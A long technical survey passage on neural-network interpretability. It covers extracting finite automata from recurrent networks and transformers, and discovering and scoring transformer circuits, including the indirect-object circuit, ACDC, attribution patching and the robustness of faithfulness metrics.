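With enough training data, choosing the smallest machine recovers the language very well. As descriptions of the networks, however, these machines have the same fault as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules. In the first row, the smallest machines must disagree with their networks on about 4.6% of the long strings, nearly all of them strings that the networks get wrong. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. The extracted machine's states do not drift in this way, so it leaves out the process that makes the network fail.

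### Kolen's objections

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that this kind of extraction ignores how automata theory defines a state. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and having activations that are close together at one moment doesn't guarantee that.

One of Kolen's examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part. An observer sees only whether the number is in the low, middle or high third of the range. Starting from 0.300 and from 0.301, the readings are identical through the seventh step. At the eighth, the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, so one reading is high and the other low. Choosing starting points that are closer together only postpones the split. Kolen also built a recurrent network with three hidden units that behaves this way. A thousand starting points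 within a ball of radius 0.01 began to give different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region the network occupies. If an extraction method assigns all thousand points to one state, that state will have several possible successors, and the results won't easily show whether the system is random or has many more states than expected.

Kolen's other objection is that the observer's choice of regions can change the complexity class of the extracted language. Suppose an observer checks at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. The sequences from wheels spinning at many different speeds form a language in which the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one. No DFA can recognise this language, because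 a DFA can't store an unlimited count. It takes a context-free grammar, roughly a machine with a stack that stores the r's and removes one for each l. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, each turn produces three runs of nearly equal length. A single stack is then not enough, because matching the second run uses up the count needed for the third, so the language is context-sensitive, a more complex class.

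This second argument is weaker against a network trained to answer yes or no. The network's output unit determines which strings it accepts, so the observer can't change the language by dividing the network's internal states into different regions. But the observer still chooses those regions, which the extracted machine's states are supposed to describe.

Hidden activations often form visible clusters, which had encouraged researchers. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) showed that clusters appear even without training. Kolen gave a network of two hidden units random weights and fed it strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language. The activations clustered according to the last two symbols, because each symbol typically maps the whole space of activations into a smaller region, so strings with the same ending land close together.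 In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols also determine the state of the DFA, so the clusters matched its states even though the network was untrained. An output unit could use such clusters, but finding them is not evidence that training produced an automaton.

Kolen conceded that none of this matters to an engineer who uses a network to design a state machine and then throws the network away. Omlin and Giles's success fits this description.

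### What robustness to noise implies

Casey (1996) gave the main reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*. A recurrent network that performs the computation of a DFA even when noise disturbs its activations must organise those activations to mimic the states of the smallest DFA for that computation. More precisely, according to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on these networks, each state of the DFA has its own closed region of activations. These regions don't overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, meaning that it contains more than isolated points or thin curves.

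The reasoning behind the result is roughly as follows. If two strings lead to different states of the smallest DFA, some continuation must get a yes after one and a no after the other. If the network's activations after the two strings were so close that noise could turn one into the other, the network would sometimes get that continuation wrong. A network that stays right must therefore keep them apart, and all the points that noise can reach from a given activation must lead to the same answers. When the next symbol arrives, every point in the region for one state has to land in the region for the correct next state:

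f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i

Here X_j is the region for the current state, f_k is the network's update for symbol k, and X_i is the region for the next state. Points may still spread apart inside a region, as in Kolen's example, but they can't cross into the wrong region. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* cites the theorem in response to Kolen's criticism. The theorem also supports the box method, because a fine enough grid can separate regions with some room in them. Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that a finite number of boxes is always enough.

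Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize...*, proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize many regular languages, because such noise occasionally pushes the activations almost anywhere. For those languages, Casey's condition can hold only if the noise is bounded. Casey had also concluded that noisy networks of finite size can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof of this corollary contained a technical error, which Casey (1998) fixed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

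Part of the correspondence doesn't need noise. Tino and colleagues consider a network that mimics a DFA exactly. If they group its activations by the outputs they lead to on all future inputs, the groups and the transitions between them reproduce the smallest equivalent DFA. A recurrent network's behaviour is therefore more closely connected to its internals than a feedforward network's is. Suppose a researcher stops the network after one string, replaces all its hidden activations with those it has after a second string, and then continues. These activations are the network's only record of past inputs, so its later outputs must be the ones it would give after the second string. A DFA with perfect fidelity on all strings therefore predicts the result of every such swap, whereas the m-of-n rule had perfect fidelity to network B but misdescribed its hidden units.

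The DFA doesn't predict the effect of changing a single unit, and such a change may produce activations that no string leads to. It also doesn't describe how the units jointly represent a state. This representation varied among the parity networks of He and colleagues, although the same two-state DFA matches all of them on six-digit strings.

Casey's theorem also has a condition that trained networks don't always meet. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained a network with two hidden units on each of Tomita's seven languages, then extracted machines at two grid resolutions, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. If a network behaves like a DFA, the number of states should stabilize as the grid gets finer. When the networks had just learned their training strings, the number grew with the finer grid in five of the seven cases, in one of them from 7,123 states to 39,200.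 With further training, it stabilized in two of those five networks but not in the other three, even after 10,000 passes through the data, which suggests that no DFA describes those three exactly. This is strong evidence, not proof, and it comes from very small networks with few training examples.

The change can be abrupt. After 371 passes, the network for the language without 000 classified all its training strings correctly, but its extracted machine had up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004, and the analysis produced the four-state DFA in the table above. The network for Tomita's fifth language showed no obvious clusters, yet its machine shrank from 21 states on the coarser grid to seven on the finer one. Blair and Pollack take this as a sign that the network behaves like a DFA but that only a fine grid reveals it. Clusters are thus neither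 necessary nor sufficient for a network to behave like an automaton.

### Learning the machine by queries

A fixed grid has far too many boxes when a network has hundreds of hidden units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead used L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from a teacher that answers two types of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that the DFA misclassifies. Like TREPAN's queries, membership queries only require running the network.

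L* could learn the language without 000 as follows. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so the first proposal has one state and accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. Adding 00 to the empty string gives 00, which the network accepts, but adding it to 0 gives 000, which the network rejects, so the empty string and 0 need separate states. Adding 0 separates 0 from 00 in the same way. The string 000 needs a fourth state because the network rejects it, and the next proposal is correct.

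Equivalence queries are the difficult part, since nobody can compare a DFA with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposal with a second, rougher machine built from regions of the network's activations. At first there is only one region. They explore the two machines in parallel, starting with short strings, and look for two kinds of conflict:

- The network's answer to a string differs from the proposal's. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the proposal.
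- One region corresponds to two different states of the proposal. Some continuation must separate those states, so Weiss and colleagues run the network on it after each of the strings that led to the region. If the network contradicts the proposal, they have a counterexample. If it agrees with the proposal, the region is too coarse, and they split it by fitting a boundary between the activations.

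Every counterexample is a string that the network has classified, so each state in the final DFA reflects a real difference in the network's classifications. The regions only help find counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues return the DFA that L* learned, because the machine built from the regions is often less accurate.

They trained one network with two layers of 100 units on each Tomita language, and recovered the correct DFA for each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random regular languages and recovered the exact target for 36 of them. The older grid method, with only two intervals per unit, couldn't finish a machine in 1,000 seconds for the networks they tried it on, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states.

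A harder test used strings of letters and balanced parentheses. This language isn't regular, because the nesting has no limit, so a DFA can only be right up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, two common types of recurrent network, on about 44,600 strings each, with nesting up to 11 levels. For comparison, they ran L* with counterexamples from random sampling. Each run had a 400-second limit.

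| Network | Fidelity, region method | Fidelity, random sampling | Depth, region method | Depth, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

A DFA that handles only two levels of nesting still agreed with the GRU on 87.12% of the training strings, the set used to measure fidelity. Each counterexample from the region method led L* to add one more level to the DFA, until the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted. The GRU had made no mistakes on its training set.

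The method also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their task. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, along with "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a useful DFA from this network. The last one L* produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. They suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned.

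Even when the two machines agree and the search ends, the network may differ from both. The rougher machine takes its transitions from one sample of activations per region, as the box method did. It therefore misses the case Kolen described, in which two strings reach the same region but later diverge. In one of the 54 experiments, the search accepted a two-state DFA that matched its network poorly. Weiss and colleagues leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

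Merrill and Tsilivis's method uses no equivalence queries. It starts from a tree with one node for every prefix of the sample strings, and merges two nodes if the network gives the same answer at both and its activation vectors there point in nearly the same direction. Comparing directions is reasonable if most activations lie near −1 or 1, since the network then has a limited number of distinct states. The method recovered machines for all seven Tomita languages. It worked better when training continued after the network had reached perfect accuracy, because the activations became more compressed. A network can thus become more like an automaton while its test score stays the same. Blair and Pollack's two late-settling networks had shown something similar.

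### Transformers

Since 2024, researchers have applied L* to transformers, which do not update a state from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine, then extracts a DFA from that machine. It describes the DFA's state transitions as a "simulation" of how the transformer works. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the DFA then reflects the states of the intermediate model, a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer. They instead apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer's activations just before the output. They also extend L* to Moore machines, in which each state can have any of several labels instead of only yes or no.

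Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of seven simple languages, extraction recovered the target machine in all three runs. On one of these, brackets nested up to two deep, the transformers' predictions first differed from the target machine's after about 45 symbols on average, so the extracted machine described the language better than it described the transformers. On parity, the transformers failed on strings longer than those in training, and the extracted machines matched only about half of their predictions near the end of the test strings. The study also found that a transformer could get a perfect score on sequence accuracy, a common test measure, when it had learned the wrong language.

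Even if the machine matched the transformer perfectly, its transitions wouldn't correspond to any step in the transformer, though its states might correspond to groups of activations. The machine moves from one state to the next, while the transformer computes its activations at each position from the whole string so far. In a one-layer model, the activations just before the output at one position have no effect on later positions. Replacing them with the activations from another string would change only the current answer, whereas changing the machine's state could change all later answers too.

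State-space models, a newer kind of language model, carry a state from token to token, so the transitions of a finite-state machine extracted from one could in principle be causally faithful. No one seems to have published such an extraction yet.

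## How circuits are found and scored in transformers

Most researchers who study the inside of a transformer look for circuits instead of state machines. They change internal values in the original network while they search, which the rule extractors of the 1990s rarely did. Their results have two parts that are easy to confuse. One is a subgraph, a list of components and connections whose effect on the output can be measured. The other is a written interpretation of what each component does.

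The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can find it by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

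The logit difference is the model's score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

For each clean sentence, Wang and colleagues made a corrupted one from the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no answer is correct. Activations from the corrupted sentence still contain the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

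Activation patching runs the model on the clean sentence, replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted sentence, and measures how far the logit difference falls. A change to one head can affect every later component, however, so the result does not show which route mattered. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to a chosen route. To test whether a head affects the output directly, it works as follows:

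1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and store the head's output.
3. Run the clean sentence again with the head's corrupted output, but keep all other attention heads at their clean values. The change can then reach the output only directly or through MLP layers.
4. Measure the logit difference, and average the change over many sentences.

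Once the test has identified the heads that affect the output, researchers can repeat it to find which earlier heads affect those heads. In the repeat, the heads already identified get the altered input, and everything after them runs as normal.

### The heads and their roles

Wang and colleagues worked backwards in this way and identified 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 in the table is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. A head "attends to" the token positions it draws information from.

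| Class | Attention in the example | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | from the last word to "Mary" | copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | from the last word to "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | from the last word to the second "John" | stop the name movers attending to "John" |
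| Duplicate token heads | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | from the second "John" to the word after the first | give the same signal by another route |
| Previous token heads | from the word after the first "John" to that "John" | supply the information that induction heads use |
| Backup name movers | varied | copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

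The evidence for the name movers is the most direct. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write to the output if it attended entirely to one name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

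The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was. To find where the position information came from, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the position had changed. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large.

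Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behavior comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers even without ablation, while the others attend to both names or to "John". An experiment on the intact model alone would have given little reason to include the backup heads in the circuit.

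### What the 87% measures

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each activation with its average over corrupted sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original difference.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a general formula for circuit faithfulness:

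faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the whole model's performance on clean inputs, b′ is its performance on corrupted inputs, and m is its performance on clean inputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it performs no better than the whole model does on corrupted inputs. If the corrupted sentences favour neither name, b′ is about 0, and the formula gives 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%.

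The share of the average logit difference that a circuit recovers differs from fidelity, which is how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer. A circuit that recovers 87% of the average difference could choose the right name in every sentence, or it could be far too confident on some sentences and wrong on others.

The size of the circuit also depends on how one counts. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each matters only at certain words, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. The test also left every MLP layer in place. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

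Wang and colleagues recognised that a circuit can score well while omitting parts the model uses. This can happen in Network B on the input (1, 1, 1), where any one of the three hidden units is enough for a positive answer. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the circuit and the model was as large as 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference.

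"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better account, although it leaves out heads that path patching had shown to affect the output. It matched the model less well than the 26-head circuit when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, and about equally badly when a targeted search chose which heads to remove.

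### Measured effects and interpreted roles

The 87% would be the same if every label in the table were wrong, because the calculation uses only the list of heads. The roles need separate evidence, and some have much more than others. For the duplicate token heads, the evidence is mainly that they attend to earlier copies of a token, even in random text. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for further checks on these heads and on the induction heads.

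The label "induction head" doesn't establish what a head does in a particular circuit. Elhage and colleagues had described these heads as continuing repeated patterns, so that if B followed A earlier, they raise the score of B after the next A. In the circuit Wang and colleagues studied, the induction heads instead give later heads information about where a name first occurred. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how this works.

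A better test of the overall account is whether it predicts something new. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names repeat. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, though Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

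Fluent descriptions of heads' roles are also easy to produce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of this circuit written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The account correctly lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but lists 7.6 and 7.9 as the S-inhibition heads. Head 7.6 is not one of the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found, but this error doesn't make the account sound less convincing.

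### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the process into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose the units of analysis, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It treats the heads and MLP layers as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another, and then does the following:

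1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

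In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, every head it kept belonged to the published circuit. But it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, and it never found them when the metric was the logit difference. This is expected, because ACDC searches for components that help performance and these heads hurt it.

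As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran the search on reset networks, which lacked the trained ability. All the methods matched the trained networks better, but two rivals to ACDC could still find subgraphs that partly matched a reset network's output. Kolen's untrained network, whose clusters resembled the states of a machine, is an earlier example of the same danger.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate:

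estimated change = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly, to estimate each edge's effect on the metric. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for all edges at once. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

Averaged over three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the effects of patching, and not well. On the task of completing Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. A method can evidently match them more closely without measuring causal effects more accurately.

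Gradients give poor estimates when a curve is flat at the starting point. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of a single activation, which is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The true change is −0.50, but the sigmoid is nearly flat at 6, so EAP estimates −0.015. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. With five points, the number they used, the estimate in this example becomes −0.35.

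"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring circuits by faithfulness instead of by overlap with circuits found earlier. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of plain EAP on every task. On subject-verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet are"), EAP's circuits had no faithfulness with fewer than 1,000 edges, because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. On the indirect-object task, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods when scored by logit difference, while true activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

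Node overlap was a poor substitute for testing a circuit's faithfulness on another task. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country shared 58% of the nodes that appeared in either. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, partly because the category circuit is much larger.

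EAP beats ACDC on overlap with older circuits, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changes the ranking again by comparing accuracy at a fixed circuit size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP, recovered only 2% to 15%. The comparison used circuit sizes that ACDC had arrived at, which may have helped ACDC, but the gap is very large.

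### Attribution graphs

A whole attention head or MLP layer usually does many unrelated things, so a circuit made of these parts is coarse. Single neurons are often no easier to interpret, because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic addressed this by replacing the MLP layers with components that are easier to interpret.

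The replacement is a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the layer's, but a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given input. Many of the features that are active respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

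Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. Errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

A model that disagrees half the time is a weak basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add an error term to every reconstruction:

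error = MLP layer's true output − transcoder's output

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. An attribution graph shows how the replacement model produces that output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

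In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by adding "DAG" after an N. The graph contains a path from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

The local replacement model is again a surrogate, though a more constrained one than TREPAN's trees. The transcoder has to match the output of each MLP layer, and the attention heads come from the original model, so the method is closer to DeepRED, which fitted trees to the activations of one layer after another. But the exact match on a single prompt is no evidence for the graph, since the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoder is. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain how their contents were computed. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs does not guarantee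 matching mechanisms, and they compare the local replacement to an approximation that is accurate at one point on a curve but drifts away from the curve elsewhere. Aytekin's decision trees, which were also exact, had a similar limit when a hidden unit took a new value.

The evidence for a graph has to come from changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6. This suppressed the features for the sum's last digit but left those for its size mostly unchanged, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had found the last digit by adding 9 and 9. If so, reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit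 coming from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

In these tests, too, Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, so the tests didn't measure whether the change affected where the model attends. The March 2025 method didn't explain attention patterns at all. In July, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly explained them through interactions between features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and added those interactions to the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since published joint replications and extensions on the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

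Attribution graphs also involve more interpretation than a list of heads. Researchers label the features, mostly by hand, and then group similar ones into the boxes of a simplified diagram. In the acronym example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts share a box, because only the initial D matters there. Ameisen and colleagues chose the grouping to suit the claim they were making, and found no automatic method that could do this reliably. Some groups include features with several unrelated meanings, such as one in the Michael Jordan box that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

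### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave the first systematic warning about faithfulness scores. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, which values they substituted for the original activations, and whether they ablated at every token position.

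The indirect-object circuit's score depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Replacing activations with those from one corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with the average over many. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations put the score above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation removes components that work against that name. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

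Ablating edges at the specified positions, the combination that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had seen such scores.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and their circuit matches the model on average. But it doesn't match on many individual sentences. Calculated prompt by prompt, its scores varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

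These procedures can be tested on a network whose mechanism is known, such as one built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks. It did badly when it resampled activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set them to zero.

Miller and colleagues showed why resampling can make a necessary edge seem unnecessary. One of the programs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One edge carries only each token's position to the attention head that needs it. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, and the network still works. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, and the network fails.

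Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit for resampling as the standard, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. So even when the program is known, the correct circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. The circuit in GPT-2 also depends on what counts as the task. Replacing activations with their average over corrupted sentences leaves out the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, because a name also comes next in every corrupted sentence, while setting activations to zero would include it.

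### When the worse circuit scores higher

These results concern how one circuit's score varies. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the score at least ranks circuits correctly. They were concerned that ablation alters the inputs to the components it leaves in place, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit might score well because it performs well on the altered inputs, rather than because it does what the intact model does.

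The experiments covered fourteen tasks. Four have published circuits in pretrained language models: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. Every comparison was between two circuits of the same size, so a larger circuit couldn't score higher simply by keeping more of the model.

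Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score used KL divergence to measure how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score was the share of the circuit's answers that matched the intact model's, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts. For comparing years, it was the share of correct answers instead. The behavioural score always used resampling, while the faithfulness score used resampling, averages or zeros. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score has the lower behavioural score.

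Geng and colleagues first made variants of the known circuits by replacing as few as one or as many as 75% of a circuit's components with components from outside it. When they used resampling for both scores, they found misrankings among these variants on all fourteen tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. No search algorithm had produced the variants, so a poor search can't explain the misrankings.

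They then compared circuits from four discovery methods, including Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table covers the four tasks on pretrained models. Each entry gives the share of pairs misranked, followed in brackets by the average difference in behavioural score in percentage points.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
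| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so in several cells the faithfulness score is only slightly better than chance. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates.

The misranking rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are less serious than they look because the average differences in that column are only one or two points, and one point is a single prompt out of 100. With two sets of 100 prompts, even a good score would misrank some pairs this close. The two scores also measure slightly different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. However, among the variants made by swapping components on the pretrained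 models, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a difference of at least five points.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a behavioural difference of at least half a point. The misranking had to appear on both sets of prompts, which excludes many chance results. For each pair, they restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt and compared the circuits' faithfulness again. They tried up to 50 choices of connections per pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

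This shows that the altered inputs contribute to the errors. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored values may contain information the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so restoring them doesn't provide a better score. Because the search gets 50 attempts per pair, it would also help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

The larger limitation is that "worse" is defined by a behavioural score, which compares answers and itself uses resampling, so it also tests circuits on altered inputs. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. In their own InterpBench results, the circuits from EAP-IG had an average behavioural score at least as high as the known circuit's on all ten tasks, and higher on nine, so this criterion would usually rank the correct circuit as worse. The study therefore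 shows that two measures of behaviour often disagree about which circuit is better, but it can't show which of them is closer to the mechanism.

MIB, a shared benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, standardises tests of how well a method locates circuits and the variables that a network computes. This removes the differences in procedure that Miller and colleagues found between studies. However, a standard procedure can still misrank circuits, and the error then affects every study that uses it.

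### Comparing circuits between networks

Researchers also use circuits to argue that two networks work the same way. In July 2026, Sheng and Fu tested such claims in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary network with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero.

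Sheng and Fu ranked each network's attention heads by the number of connections they had in the extracted circuit and took the top ten. The overlap between two networks' lists (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either list) averaged 0.666, largely because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program ordered these by head number, so it tended to pick the same ones in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, about the same as the 0.155 expected by chance.

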